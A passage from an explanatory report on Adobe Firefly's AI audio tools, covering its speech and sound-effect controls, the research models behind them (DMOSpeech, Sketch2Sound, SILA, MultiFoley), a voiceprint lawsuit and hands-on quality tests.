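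According to Adobe's *Generate speech from text*, a user of the Firefly model next pastes in a script or imports it as a DOCX or TXT file, then chooses a language and accent together, such as English (US) or English (India). TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly just added three new AI audio tools for creators* reported that the tool can also detect the language from the text. Two sliders set the voice's speed and pitch.

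Other controls apply to particular places in the script:

- **Pauses.** The user puts the cursor where the voice should stop and adds a pause. It lasts one second by default, and Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text* gives a range of 0.25 to 3 seconds.
- **Tone.** The user highlights some words and picks a tone from one of four categories: neutral, positive, negative or expressive. A coloured label then appears in front of the words, as Adobe's *Add tone to the speech text* explains.
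- **Pronunciation.** The user highlights a word and types it the way it should sound. The example in Adobe's *Fix pronunciation in the speech text* is "uhn-fer-GET-uh-buhl" for "unforgettable".

For the lamp script, the company highlights "read", types "reed" and listens to the result. It then chooses between "Fix", which changes only that instance, and "Fix all", which changes the word throughout the script. If the next line is "I read about it in a magazine last year", "Fix all" would wrongly put "reed" there too.

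Punctuation also affects the delivery. Adobe's *Generate text-to-speech audio for any project* recommends commas where the voice should pause, question marks to make it sound curious, and exclamation marks to make it sound excited.

To preview a passage, the user highlights it and presses Play. When it sounds right, the user selects Generate and then Download. Adobe advises listening to the whole recording again after fixing a pronunciation. In *Correcting pronunciation*, BernardJTB (2026) described a fix that worked in the preview but not in the finished audio.

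Adobe wrote its instructions for pauses, tone and pronunciation in October 2025, during the beta. TechRadar's reviewer found all three controls in the tool on the day of the August release.

### Adobe's voices or ElevenLabs'

Adobe advertises Generate Speech as supporting "over 20 languages", but most of them come from a partner model by ElevenLabs. Adobe's current list for its own model, dated 11 August 2026, has eight languages in twelve regional variants. Adobe listed the same twelve in November 2025, so the selection did not grow during the beta. On one product page, Adobe attributes the "more than 20 languages" to the partner model.

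| | Firefly Speech Model | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 8: Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Spanish | 29, including Chinese and the other seven |
| English accents | US, India | US, UK, Australia, Canada |
| Other regional variants | French: France, Canada. Spanish: Spain, Argentina, Latin America | French: France, Canada. Spanish: Spain, Mexico. Portuguese: Brazil, Portugal. Arabic: Saudi Arabia, UAE |
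| Voices | Probably 45 in August 2026 | No separate count from Adobe |
| Settings for the whole voice | Speed, pitch | Speed, stability, similarity, style exaggeration, speaker boost |
| Controls for particular places | Pauses, tone, pronunciation | None listed |
| Terms | Adobe calls the output commercially safe and indemnifies enterprise customers | Adobe's commercial-safety promise does not extend to it |

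The languages and accents in the table come from Adobe's product page. A company that wants a British narrator or a voiceover in Japanese or Portuguese has to use ElevenLabs. Only Adobe's model offers Indian English and Argentine Spanish.

Sources differ on how many voices Generate Speech offers. Slator reported more than 70 in October 2025, including voices from Adobe's partners. TechRadar's reviewer chose from a list of 45 in August 2026, and Adobe states "over 60" on an undated product page. The list of 45 was probably for the Firefly model alone, because the reviewer mentions the tone and pronunciation controls, which Adobe documents only for that model. The two larger figures probably cover both models, although Adobe may also have added or removed voices between counts.

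The Firefly model also lets the user mark up individual words. For ElevenLabs, Adobe's *Generate speech using partner models*, updated two days before the release, lists only settings that affect the whole performance. Higher stability makes the voice more consistent, similarity sets how closely the result resembles the chosen voice, and style exaggeration changes how strongly it follows that voice's style. The page doesn't mention tone labels, inserted pauses or pronunciation fixes. An ElevenLabs user who wanted "read" pronounced "reed" would probably have to spell it that way in the script, which the find-and-replace tool can do.

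In *Generate realistic AI voiceovers with ElevenLabs in Firefly*, Adobe recommends its own model for "high-quality, natural-sounding voices" and ElevenLabs for "emotional range and contextual understanding".

Some employees can't choose ElevenLabs until their company allows it. In the forum thread *Error generating speech*, maxit Česká republika (2025) got only error messages until an administrator setting for third-party models was switched on. In another thread, *Trying to generate speech using the ElevenLabs model* (WPLoughlin, 2026), a volunteer attributed similar errors to legal restrictions in Texas and Illinois. The Adobe staff who replied did not confirm this, and the user was in North Carolina.

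### From spelling to sound

Speech synthesis generally involves working out the pronunciation, setting the timing and pitch, and generating the sound. *DMOSpeech* (Li, Kumar and Jin, 2024) shows how these tasks work together in a research system.

English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation, so software first converts the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. "Read" becomes either /riːd/ or /rɛd/. The surrounding words often show which is right, as in "I read it yesterday", and a good system can use them. Either pronunciation fits "I read by this lamp every night", so the software has to guess unless the user types "reed" to get /riːd/.

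The lamp sentence has about 20 phonemes. DMOSpeech estimates the length of the recording by multiplying the number of phonemes by the chosen speaker's average time per phoneme. At 0.08 seconds per phoneme, the sentence would last about 1.6 seconds.

Some systems then predict a separate duration and pitch for every phoneme, but DMOSpeech fixes only the total length. Its network divides those 1.6 seconds among the phonemes, and sets where the pitch rises and falls, while it generates the sound.

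DMOSpeech generates that sound by latent diffusion, as Woosh does, with the phonemes taking the place of a description. It also needs a sample of the voice. During training, Li and colleagues left up to half of each recording free of noise:

xₜ ← xₜ · (1 − m) + x₀ · m

Here xₜ is the noisy version of the recording and x₀ is the clean one. The mask, m, is 1 in the part left clean and 0 everywhere else. The network always received some clean speech and learned to fill in the rest to match. To produce a new sentence, the system puts the voice sample in the clean part and generates the rest in the same voice.

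Other systems are autoregressive, meaning they produce speech piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before. Longer recordings therefore take more steps.

Adobe hasn't explained how its tone labels work. It may have trained the model on recordings labelled by tone, so that "excited" became another input alongside the phonemes. Or the tool may switch to a voice sample in which the speaker sounds excited, since a system like DMOSpeech copies the manner of a sample as well as the voice. In both cases the phonemes would stay the same, so a label on "read" would not correct its vowel. The label would instead change things like pitch, loudness and roughness, which Li and colleagues measured as signs of emotion. An excited label on "every night" would probably give those words a higher and more varied pitch.

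### DMOSpeech, research from Adobe's lab

DMOSpeech is partly Adobe's work. Kumar and Jin were at Adobe Research, and Li, of Columbia University, worked on it during an internship at the company. They published it a year before Generate Speech entered beta. Adobe has not said that the product uses DMOSpeech, so the paper's results show what Adobe's researchers could do in 2024 but can't be treated as a test of the Firefly Speech Model.

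The team began with a diffusion model of 450 million parameters. They trained it on 57,706 hours of speech by 7,439 people, from a public collection of audiobook readings. This model, the teacher, needed 128 steps to produce a recording. They then distilled it into a student model that needs only four. The student's recordings, taken together, had to have the same statistical properties as the teacher's, but the student could follow a different path from noise to speech.

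Cutting the steps also made a new kind of training practical. Li and colleagues wanted to train the model directly on two scores: whether speech-recognition software could make out the right words, and whether the voice matched the sample. Working backwards from a score through 128 steps would take far too much computation. With so few steps, it became feasible. For the voice score, a speaker-recognition network turns each voice into a list of numbers, and training reduces this quantity:

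L = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Here e₁ is the list for the sample and e₂ is the list for the generated speech. L is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, which means the network treats the voices as the same. L grows as the directions diverge.

For the listening tests, the team recruited native English speakers who had experience making content or editing audio and video. The team collected 1,000 responses, each covering 30 clips, and discarded those from people who failed hidden checks. Listeners scored naturalness and similarity to the voice sample from 1 to 5. In the comparison below, listeners rated 80 clips per system, and software counted word errors on a larger set. DiTTo-TTS and XTTS are speech systems from other groups.

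| | Naturalness | Voice similarity | Word errors | Computing time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.37 | 3.51 | 2.19% | – |
| DMOSpeech, 4 steps | 4.27 | 4.35 | 1.94% | 0.07 s |
| Teacher, 128 steps | 4.22 | 4.03 | 9.51% | 0.96 s |
| DiTTo-TTS | 4.28 | 4.16 | 2.56% | 0.16 s |
| XTTS | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.93% | 0.37 s |

The clearest gain is in speed, as DMOSpeech ran almost 14 times faster than its teacher on the same graphics processor. The DiTTo-TTS time comes from its own paper and was measured on unknown hardware. In naturalness, DMOSpeech was about level with DiTTo-TTS and slightly below real speech. It was rated more natural than its teacher, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in this test, though it was significant in a smaller one.

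The word-error figures overstate the method's benefit. Faulty editing of the training data had cut off the ends of some sentences, and the teacher learned to do the same in about 10% of its recordings. Much of the student's improvement came from no longer cutting sentences short. Word errors are also a poor test of pronunciation in the lamp sentence, because speech-recognition software can write "read" for either pronunciation.

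Oddly, listeners thought the synthetic speech sounded more like the sample than another real recording of the same person did. This is probably because people sound different from one recording to the next, while DMOSpeech imitates one particular recording. Li and colleagues regard this as a risk, since speaker-recognition software gave the same result. They call for better detection and watermarking of synthetic speech.

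Training on the voice score alone lowered naturalness to 4.07 and raised word errors to 6.62%, so both scores were needed to get the balance in the table. The finished model also gave less varied readings than the teacher. When it read the same text in the same voice 50 times, a measure of pitch variation was 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the teacher. Listeners didn't seem to mind, but it would be a drawback for someone who presses Generate again hoping for a different performance.

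### Can users clone a voice?

Generate Speech apparently can't clone a user's own voice. In Adobe's instructions for both models, the user picks a voice from a list, and neither set includes a way to upload a sample. The similarity slider for ElevenLabs refers to the selected voice. On Adobe's user forum, *Clone a voice in AI* (2025) requested a tool that would read text in the user's own voice, and the forum lists the request as open for voting. Someone who replied was already using ElevenLabs directly for this.

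Adobe has had technology for copying voices since at least 2016, when Zeyu Jin, who later co-wrote DMOSpeech, demonstrated Project VoCo. It could add new words to a recording in the speaker's own voice after analysing about 20 minutes of their speech. Firefly's translation tools also copy voices, using a separate Firefly Voice Model. This model translates a recording into another language while "matching the original speaker's voice", according to an Adobe description quoted in Loevy & Loevy's *Dorcus v Adobe Complaint* (2026). A user can therefore have their own voice speak French in Firefly, but only by recording the words in another language first.

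Users could still deceive people with the stock voices, for example by having one read a fake statement and presenting it as a real official's. Adobe's rules for generative AI, dated 15 May 2026, prohibit impersonating other people, spreading deceptive content that could cause real-world harm, and violating publicity rights, which protect a person's identity from commercial use without permission. Adobe says it may review prompts and results, automatically and by hand, and can disable accounts. The rules don't mention voices specifically and make no exception for parody.

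### Whose voices did Adobe use?

Adobe has said very little about where the tool's voices and training data come from. Alexandru Costin told The Verge in October 2025 that "we purchased music and voice from IP owners", meaning the owners of the rights to the recordings. Adobe also says of Firefly in general that it doesn't mine the web or video hosting sites for training material. It is unclear from these statements who recorded the stock voices, or whether a voice like Patrick belongs to a single performer. An Adobe community manager told anoopvijayan (2025), in *Firefly Generative Speech Beta be used my data to train*, that Adobe does not train its Firefly models on what users submit to the tool.

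Seven broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois dispute Adobe's account of its training data. They sued the company in May 2026 under a state law that requires a person's written consent before a business collects their voiceprint, a measurement of the voice that can identify them. Their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, allege in the complaint that Adobe took recordings from services such as YouTube, Spotify and Audible. They make that allegation "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. They argue, in part, that the models must have needed tens of thousands of hours of speech, more than Adobe's purchases could explain.

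That inference is weak. DMOSpeech was trained on nearly 58,000 hours of speech from a single public collection, so a large amount of speech doesn't by itself suggest that it came from Spotify or YouTube. But the plaintiffs also argue that neither buying a recording from its owner nor the expiry of its copyright amounts to consent from the person speaking. If a court agrees, Adobe could lose even if Costin's statement is entirely true.

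Choosing ElevenLabs would not avoid the dispute, because the same lawyers sued that company three days before they sued Adobe. Their complaint against Adobe nonetheless cites ElevenLabs' marketplace for celebrity voices, where performers or their estates sign contracts, as an example Adobe should have followed. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists seven other companies that the same plaintiffs are suing, including Google and Meta. By early August, both had asked judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

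## How Generate Sound Effects works

The lamp company's 40-second video is too long for Generate Sound Effects, which accepts files of up to 30 seconds. The company would first have to trim the video to the part that needs a sound, such as a ten-second shot of a hand switching on the lamp. It could then describe the sound in words and, optionally, record someone imitating it.

### Making a sound from text

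The company follows the steps in Adobe's *Generate sound effects using text prompts*. It uploads its shot and moves the playhead, which marks the current position on the timeline, to the moment when the finger presses the switch. It then types a prompt such as "click of a small metal lamp switch" and selects Generate. The tool offers several variations. The company plays them and picks one, which the tool places at the playhead.

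If the click comes slightly early, the company can drag the clip along the timeline. It can also trim either end of the clip, change the volume, or mute, rename, download or delete the clip. To try another variation, the company selects the clip and then selects the replacement.

Sounds that overlap need separate tracks. The tool allows five tracks in addition to the uploaded file. Adobe's example puts a babbling stream on one track and birdsong on another, over a generated video of the Amazon. The lamp company might add rain on a window under the click. Separate tracks let the company balance the two volumes. They also mean the model doesn't have to generate both sounds at once, which related research models may do poorly.

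The tool makes effects and background ambience but not music or speech. Adobe lists WAV as the download format for sound alone and MP4 for video with sound. Uploading a file is optional, so a podcaster can generate a door slam on an empty timeline.

Firefly's separate video editor, which was in beta in March 2026, includes a version of the same feature. According to Adobe's *Generate Sound effects*, this version adds a duration slider, returns four variations of up to 30 seconds each and accepts prompts only in English. Adobe's August instructions for the standalone tool don't mention a language restriction.

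### Adding a voice recording

Adobe's Voice to sound effects option lets users guide a sound's timing and volume with their voice. In a prompt, they can request a lion's roar but can't easily specify that it should begin when the lion opens its mouth and fade as it turns away. Adobe's *Generate sound effects using your voice as a guide* illustrates the option with a silent, AI-generated video of a lion.

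To add a roar to a video of a lion, the user places the playhead, presses Record, waits for a three-second countdown and roars along with the lion. The recording can last 30 seconds or as long as the video, whichever is shorter. The user then types "lion roaring" and generates the sound. Firefly takes the source of the sound from the prompt and its timing and loudness from the recording. The user's voice should not be audible in the result.

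The mobile app offers a similar choice between "Short sound", which needs only a description, and "Add timing", which also uses the user's voice. On the web, the user can upload an audio file instead of performing live. For example, someone who can't imitate a gallop well with their voice could upload a recording of their fingers drumming on a desk.

### Does the tool analyse the video?

When Adobe launched the beta of Generate Sound Effects in 2025, it attributed the match between sound and footage to "the energy and rhythm of your voice". On that account, the user watches the footage and times their vocal performance to it, and the software takes the timing from the voice, so it doesn't need to examine the footage. Adobe's advertising in August 2026 could suggest otherwise, because it promised sounds that "match the action, timing and energy of your content".

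The documented workflow supports the earlier explanation, since the tool works without video and accepts audio files in place of footage. Adobe's product page describes the tool as analysing the words of a prompt and doesn't mention it analysing pictures. Engadget's *Adobe Firefly can now generate sound effects from your audio cues*, which reported on a demonstration before the beta launch, said the model takes intensity and timing from the recording.

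Adobe also tends to advertise video analysis when a tool has it. Adobe Research wrote that Generate Soundtrack, now Generate Music, "first analyzes a user's short video". Subramaniam listed voice as the guide for Generate Sound Effects in Premiere, and video analysis as the basis of a separate beta tool, Generate Soundscape. RedShark News' *Adobe Premiere gets timeline-based Generative Media Tool, new Color Mode features* draws the same distinction and says the video generator is the tool that samples frames from the surrounding project.

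Generate Sound Effects therefore almost certainly doesn't use the picture to choose or time a sound, although Adobe hasn't said so. The sounds match the action, as Adobe claims, only if the user matches them. With only a text prompt, the user can line up a single click by moving the clip. Three footsteps are harder to line up, because the gaps between them may not fit the actor's walk, and moving the clip shifts all three together.

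Editors who want automatic timing have to use Soundscape in Premiere. According to Digital Production's *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video* (2026), it produces two tracks of ambience and two of effects timed to the action, each in four variations. The editor then has sixteen pieces of audio to listen to, and ProVideo Coalition found some out of sync.

### Sketch2Sound turns a roar into three curves

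The voice option is the only part of the three audio tools with a clear published origin. It comes from Sketch2Sound, a method that Adobe Research and Northwestern University published in December 2024. Its creators later said it was in the Firefly beta. Flores Garcia and colleagues wanted to let sound designers shape a generated sound by performing it, much as Foley artists perform a film's sound effects in time with the picture.

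Sketch2Sound doesn't transform the recording of the voice. It measures three properties of the recording, 40 times a second, and gives only those measurements to the generator:

- **Loudness.** Software adds up the strength of the sound across all frequencies, giving more weight to those that people hear best.
- **Spectral centroid.** This is the average frequency of the sound, with stronger frequencies counting for more. A higher value generally means a brighter sound.
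- **Pitch.** A neural network estimates how likely each possible musical pitch is. The method sets all probabilities below 0.1 to zero, because the small ones can carry traces of what made the sound.

The spectral centroid can be written as

centroid = Σ(f · m) / Σm

where f is a frequency and m is its strength. If a sound has equal parts at 200 Hz and 1,000 Hz, its centroid is 600 Hz. If the higher part is three times as strong, the centroid rises to 800 Hz. The pitch in both cases might be the same, which is why the method measures the two separately.

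Suppose the user watching the lion stays silent for half a second and then roars for two seconds. At 40 measurements a second, each curve has 100 points. Loudness stays near zero for the first 20 points, climbs quickly and then dies away. The centroid rises as the user's mouth opens and drops as the roar sinks into a growl. The pitch might fall from 150 Hz to 100 Hz, or about seven semitones. Only the prompt identifies the sound as a lion's.

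### Smoothing the performance

When a person imitates a lion's roar, their voice may wobble or crack, and a generator that followed every wobble would produce a lion that sounded partly human. Flores Garcia and colleagues therefore smooth the curves with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value among its neighbours.

For example, if five loudness readings in a row are 2, 3, 9, 3 and 2, the filter changes the 9 in the centre to 3, removing the brief spike. It preserves a sudden start much better than averaging does. With a window of three readings, the median filter leaves the sequence 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 unchanged, whereas averaging would spread the jump over several readings. This makes it a sensible choice for sound effects, where it matters exactly when a sound starts.

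The window size determines how closely the generator follows the performance. During training, the researchers picked a random size between 1 and 25 readings (up to about 0.6 seconds) so the model learned to work with both detailed and rough curves. A user can choose a short window for a well-performed imitation, or a long one for a sound that no human voice can reproduce accurately. Adobe's instructions for Firefly don't include such a setting.

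### Adding the curves to an existing model

Sketch2Sound starts with a latent diffusion model that can already generate sounds from text. It represents each fortieth of a second of audio as a list of 64 numbers, so the curves line up with the latent, one reading per frame. The method then adds the controls to the noisy latent:

z′ = z + p(c)

Here z is the noisy latent, c is a control curve and p is a linear layer, which uses multiplications to turn each reading into a list of numbers the right size to add to the frame. Each control has its own layer. These layers add much less to the network than Music ControlNet, Adobe's earlier method for music, which copied half of the network.

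The model trains on ordinary sound effects, so it needs no recordings of people imitating things. The researchers measure each effect's loudness, brightness and pitch curves, smooth them, and train the model to recover the effect from noise, using the caption and the curves as guides. After 40,000 steps of this extra training, the model has learned how the curves relate to real sounds. When the user generates a sound, their curves replace those of the training recording, and the model produces a lion sound that follows them.

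During training, the researchers also left out each control 20% of the time, the caption 20% of the time, and everything together another 20% of the time, so the finished model can work with only one or two of the curves. It has separate guidance scales for text and controls, and the researchers found informally that 5 for text and 1 for controls worked well.

### What the experiments found

The team tested Sketch2Sound on VimSketch, a collection of about 12,000 vocal imitations with descriptions of the imitated sounds. Each version of the model generated 10,000 sounds of up to five seconds. Below, a higher text match is better, and lower is better in every other column. The last column gives the Fréchet distance from a private set of 40,000 high-quality sound effects.

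| Controls and smoothing | Text match | Loudness error (dB) | Centroid error (semitones) | Pitch error (semitones) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.273 | 13.41 | 10.34 | 13.91 | 2.57 |
| Loudness, median filter | 0.230 | 3.88 | 10.37 | 12.45 | 2.69 |
| Loudness and centroid, median filter | 0.219 | 3.60 | 4.39 | 11.17 | 2.67 |
| All three, median filter | 0.211 | 3.60 | 4.43 | 1.49 | 2.51 |
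| All three, low-pass filter | 0.166 | 2.19 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 3.30 |
| All three, no filter | 0.152 | 1.87 | 3.21 | 0.45 | 3.53 |

The control curves reduced the average pitch error from more than an octave with text alone to about a semitone and a half with all three. Each curve mainly improved the property it measured.

The tradeoff is that the full method matches the prompt less closely, scoring 23% lower than the text-only model. Judging by ear, Flores Garcia and colleagues call the difference near negligible in most cases. Audio quality hardly changed as measured by the distance in the table, but a second version of that distance, which uses a different network to compare the sounds, worsened from 0.27 to 0.312. All of these measures are automatic, so they don't show whether listeners would notice.

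Without smoothing, the model followed the voice most closely but produced the worst results on the other measures. The researchers described the output as "speechlike", which for the lion would mean a roar that sounded like a person doing an impression. The low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from a curve, did only slightly better. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the low-pass setting tested kept changes as fast as ten times a second, most of which the median filter removed. Heavier low-pass filtering might have narrowed the gap.

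The team also found that curves can change what the sound contains. With the prompt "forest ambience" and random bursts of loudness, the model put birdsong in the bursts. It had probably learned that sudden loud sounds in forest recordings tend to be birds. Background noise from the user's room also affected the centroid curve during pauses, so the generated sound could take on some of the room's character. Firefly may have the same weakness, so it would be safer to record a roar somewhere quiet.

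Adobe's help page says that the recording guides only "the timing and energy" of the effect, which seems to mean the loudness curve alone. Adobe may have left out Sketch2Sound's other two controls, pitch and brightness, or it may have simplified the explanation. If the tool followed pitch as closely as the full Sketch2Sound, someone with a high voice who imitated a lion would get a high-pitched lion. Based on the test results, using loudness alone would also match prompts slightly better.

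### Describing acoustics with SILA

Sketch2Sound controls how a sound changes from moment to moment. *SILA* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, which is that generators often ignore words like "soft" or "echoing". It details the approach that Nieto outlined in his talk, in which software measures each training recording and adds the measurements, in words, to the recording's caption.

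An AI model first listens to a recording and drafts a caption. A language model then rewrites the draft using the file's title, keywords and other labels. After that, software appends the acoustic descriptions. The team's example begins with the rumble of a storm and continues "& loudness: soft, & pitch: low, & reverb: very wet", followed by brightness, fade and duration. ("Wet" is studio slang for a sound with a lot of echo.)

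The team gave loudness labels only to recordings that were clearly soft or clearly loud. On a standard loudness scale where 0 is the loudest, soft meant between −55 and −40, and loud meant between −30 and −15. The training collection had too few echoing sounds, so the team made more by adding artificial reverberation to existing recordings.

A model trained without these labels gave almost the same average reverberation time whether the prompt asked for "dry" (0.55) or "very wet" (0.51). A model trained with them gave 0.11 and 0.84. When asked for three seconds of sound, the model without labels averaged 4.87 seconds and the model with them averaged 3.12. The labels barely changed overall realism.

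In a listening test of four systems, 22 people picked SILA's sound as the best match for the whole caption 72% of the time. The test compared SILA with three generators from other groups but not with the team's own model trained without the labels, so some of SILA's lead may come from a better underlying model or better recordings. The measurements above are stronger evidence for the method itself.

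SILA could make the lion's roar sound distant, because the model learned that a soft sound differs in character from a loud one turned down. It couldn't make the roar start when the lion's mouth opens, because each label applies to the whole clip. Kumar and colleagues also had not tested prompts that combine several kinds of sound.

### MultiFoley takes its timing from the picture

Researchers at Adobe Research and the University of Michigan have also built a model that does what the August wording suggests. *Video-Guided Foley Sound Generation with Multimodal Controls* (Chen, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiFoley, which adds sound to silent eight-second videos. The work came a month before Sketch2Sound and SILA.

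MultiFoley uses a network trained to relate pictures to sounds. For each second of video, this network produces eight lists of 512 numbers. The model stretches the sequence of lists to fit its 40 audio frames a second and attaches it to the noisy latent, so each audio frame is paired with the numbers for the same moment of video. The user can still choose the sound with a prompt. With the lion video and the prompt "cat meowing", the model should produce a meow timed to the lion's mouth without anyone having to perform the sound.

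To learn this timing, the model needed videos with their original sound. The team used 168,000 clips from VGGSound, a research collection drawn from YouTube, and added 400,000 professional sound effects with captions but no video. The YouTube audio was often noisy, so the team labelled it "low quality" in the captions and the professional effects "high quality". The user can then ask for "high quality" and get the cleaner sound of the professional effects with timing learned from the YouTube clips.

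On 8,702 test videos, software estimated an average timing error of 0.80 seconds for MultiFoley, compared with 0.87 for the best of seven earlier systems. As in Woosh's tests, even the videos' own soundtracks scored well above zero (0.62 seconds after passing through the same codec). In a harder test, the team asked for sounds that didn't match the pictures, such as a typewriter that sounds like a piano. The error was 0.81 seconds with the video and 1.38 when the model worked from text alone.

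In 400 comparisons by 20 people, listeners judged MultiFoley's sound better synchronised than that of an earlier system, FoleyCrafter, 94.5% of the time. But FoleyCrafter was a weak comparison for timing, since its estimated errors in the harder test were nearly as large as those from generating sound from text alone. Chen and colleagues report that MultiFoley struggles with prompts that involve several events, and often confuses when each should happen.

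Adobe could not have released this version in Firefly without breaking its own rules. Adobe says it trains the sound-effects tool only on licensed and public-domain data, and this version was trained on a collection of YouTube videos. A commercial version would need a large licensed set of videos with well-recorded, synchronised sound. Sketch2Sound avoids the problem because it learns timing from sound effects alone, and the user watches the video instead of the model. This may be one reason voice control reached the product first.

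### From the research to GenSFX

Adobe Research (2025) calls the finished tool GenSFX and describes it as a collaboration between researchers and product teams. It credits two researchers, Justin Salamon and Oriol Nieto, and a designer, Adolfo Hernandez Santisteban. Salamon, Nieto and their colleague Prem Seetharaman are co-authors on all three papers. The Sketch2Sound and MultiFoley papers thank Hernandez Santisteban for advice on sound design.

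The same people worked on the prototype, Project Super Sonic. Adobe Research (2024) names Salamon as its presenter and lists Seetharaman, Nieto, Hernandez Santisteban and Hugo Flores Garcia, then an intern, among his collaborators. Sketch2Sound appeared two months later, with Flores Garcia as lead author.

Super Sonic users could request a sound by typing a prompt, performing the timing by voice or clicking on an object in the video. When they clicked on an object, object-recognition software created a prompt from it, according to ITdaily's *Adobe Project Super Sonic generates AI sound for videos*. Firefly includes the typing and voice options, along with the layered timeline and the choice of variations, but Adobe's current instructions don't mention clicking on objects. Even in the prototype, that feature seems to have used the picture only to identify a sound, not to time it.

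Adobe Research considers the voice feature the most innovative part of GenSFX, but its account doesn't name Sketch2Sound or any other paper. The link to Sketch2Sound rests on its creators' own statement, and no comparable statement connects SILA or MultiFoley to the product. SILA would be easy for Adobe to adopt because it changes only the captions and works with any text-based generator. Users would see no new button, and a good result from adding "distant" or "dry" to a Firefly prompt wouldn't prove that Adobe used SILA.

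Some evidence suggests that Adobe builds several tools on one base. Adobe Research's *When audio runs short, Premiere Pro extends ambience and room tone* (2025) says that a Premiere feature for lengthening audio clips uses "the same foundation" as the sound-effects model. The three research models also share a format of 40 frames a second, with 64 numbers per frame. If Adobe has such a base, it could add voice control with little extra work, as Sketch2Sound did. Adobe has not said whether the Firefly Audio Model uses that format, which of the three curves it follows or how much it smooths them.

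## How good the results sound

Adobe describes the output of all three tools as "studio-quality" but doesn't define the term. It could refer to the file's technical format, the absence of audible faults, how well the sound fits the request, or whether an editor can use it in a finished mix without repairs. A sound can meet one of these standards and still be useless to an editor because it fails another, such as when it fits the request but has an audible hiss.

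### What Adobe specifies

The file format is the easiest aspect of sound quality to check, because two numbers mostly describe it, the sampling rate and the bit depth. The highest frequency a file can hold is half its sampling rate. CDs use 44,100 samples a second, which covers frequencies up to 22,050 Hz, slightly beyond human hearing, and video normally uses 48,000. Bit depth is the number of binary digits in each sample. Each extra bit adds about 6 decibels to the range between the loudest possible sound and the faint noise that rounding causes, so a CD's 16 bits give about 96 decibels and the 24 bits common in studios give about 144.

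Adobe promises a WAV file in its instructions for Generate Music but doesn't give the sampling rate or bit depth. It also omits them from its product page for sound effects, where it advertises "studio-grade" audio. WAV files can hold studio recordings, but they can also hold 8-bit sound at 8,000 samples a second, which is roughly telephone quality. Users can find both numbers in a downloaded file's properties. A high sampling rate doesn't guarantee detail, because software can convert a dull recording to 48,000 samples a second without adding any.

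Adobe offers no measurements for the other meanings of "good". In August, it promised "clear, natural voiceovers" and audio "ready for finished work", but cited no listening test. The figures it quoted from the Berklee survey cover how often people post videos and use music, not how Firefly sounds. A finished mix may also need each instrument on a separate track, so that an editor can lower the melody under a voice and keep the drums, but Adobe's instructions describe one complete file per variation.

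Adobe Research already called the music "studio-quality" when the tool entered beta in October 2025, so the label is not evidence that the sound improved before the August release.

### TechRadar's test

Steve Clark of TechRadar tried all three tools for an article published on 20 August 2026, the day they left beta. His test was informal and had no blind comparison, but it covered the finished tools, and the article describes what he entered.

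For music, Clark uploaded a 27-second clip he had filmed for a writing tablet review. Firefly suggested the prompt "a calm, thoughtful song with ambient electronic style for a product demonstration". Within a couple of seconds it produced four tracks, which he found "a bit generic" but usable in a hurry. He then added "jazz", "cinematic", "vlog" and "trailer" to the prompt and raised the energy from low to medium. He called the new results a big improvement. He changed five things at once, and each generation starts from new random noise, so we can't tell which change helped.

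For speech, Clark pasted in Shelley's poem "Ozymandias" and chose a voice. He doesn't name the speech model, but it was probably Adobe's own. He had to adjust the pauses to space out the lines, and the voice pronounced "land" as "lan". He also disliked having to select the whole passage to preview it. He thought the speech far better than old robotic voices but no match for a performer when a line needs nuance.

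The sound effects test went worst at first. Clark uploaded a 12-second clip comparing two tablets, described a sound and clicked "Enhance Prompt", which added detail. The final prompt was "A sliding whistle descending softly with a metallic timbre and gentle resonance". He found all four results ear-piercing. He then switched to a different sound, 12 seconds of "crickets in a field", which he found more soothing. After trying a range of effects, he couldn't tell Firefly's from those on an old sound-effects CD.

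Clark ranked Generate Music first and judged its output good enough for product demos, reviews and business explainers. He didn't expect any of the tools to replace professional composers, performers or sound designers soon. His test therefore supports the view that the music and many of the effects are good enough for everyday online video, which is a narrower claim than Adobe's.

### Other tests and reported faults

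There is little other hands-on evidence, and most of it concerns the betas. JikGuard's *Adobe Firefly can now generate AI sound effects for videos* (2025), a repost of a first look by the technology site ZDNET, was enthusiastic about the sound-effects beta in July 2025. In October 2026, TIME's *Adobe Firefly Generate Soundtrack* (2026) gave the music tool, under its old name, a special mention among the year's best inventions, which is an award rather than a listening test.

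Users have reported a more serious fault in Generate Speech. Robert_Wildermuth2527 (2026) wrote on 30 January, in *Each time I use the firefly voiceover generation*, that switching voices made the tool read his English text in another language while the language setting was on automatic. A community manager replied that Adobe had seen a few similar reports. She generated the same text twice, first with automatic detection and then with English (US) selected. The second version sounded "noticeably clearer and more polished", but she couldn't reproduce a full change of language.

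A week later, another user in the thread complained of wasted credits and of speech that didn't match the chosen voice and sounded almost like a different language. Selecting the language by hand is therefore a sensible precaution. Adobe did not announce a fix in the thread. Clark didn't report the problem in August, but he describes only one recording, so this is weak evidence that Adobe had fixed it.

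Some reported faults are unrelated to sound quality. In *unable to download firefly generated sound effects* (2026), a user had built three tracks of effects for a silent video but got only an error when trying to download the result. Nobody replied, so it is unclear whether Adobe fixed the problem. These are isolated complaints, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many people used the tools successfully.

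### How researchers measure generated audio

The most direct way to measure how good generated audio sounds is to ask people to rate it. Listeners typically score each clip from 1 to 5, and researchers average the scores. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025), a paper on evaluating music generators, calls human evaluation the "golden standard" but notes that it is inherently subjective. Two people may score the same clip differently, and the average depends on who listened and what else they heard, so a 4.2 in one study can't be compared directly with a 4.0 in another.

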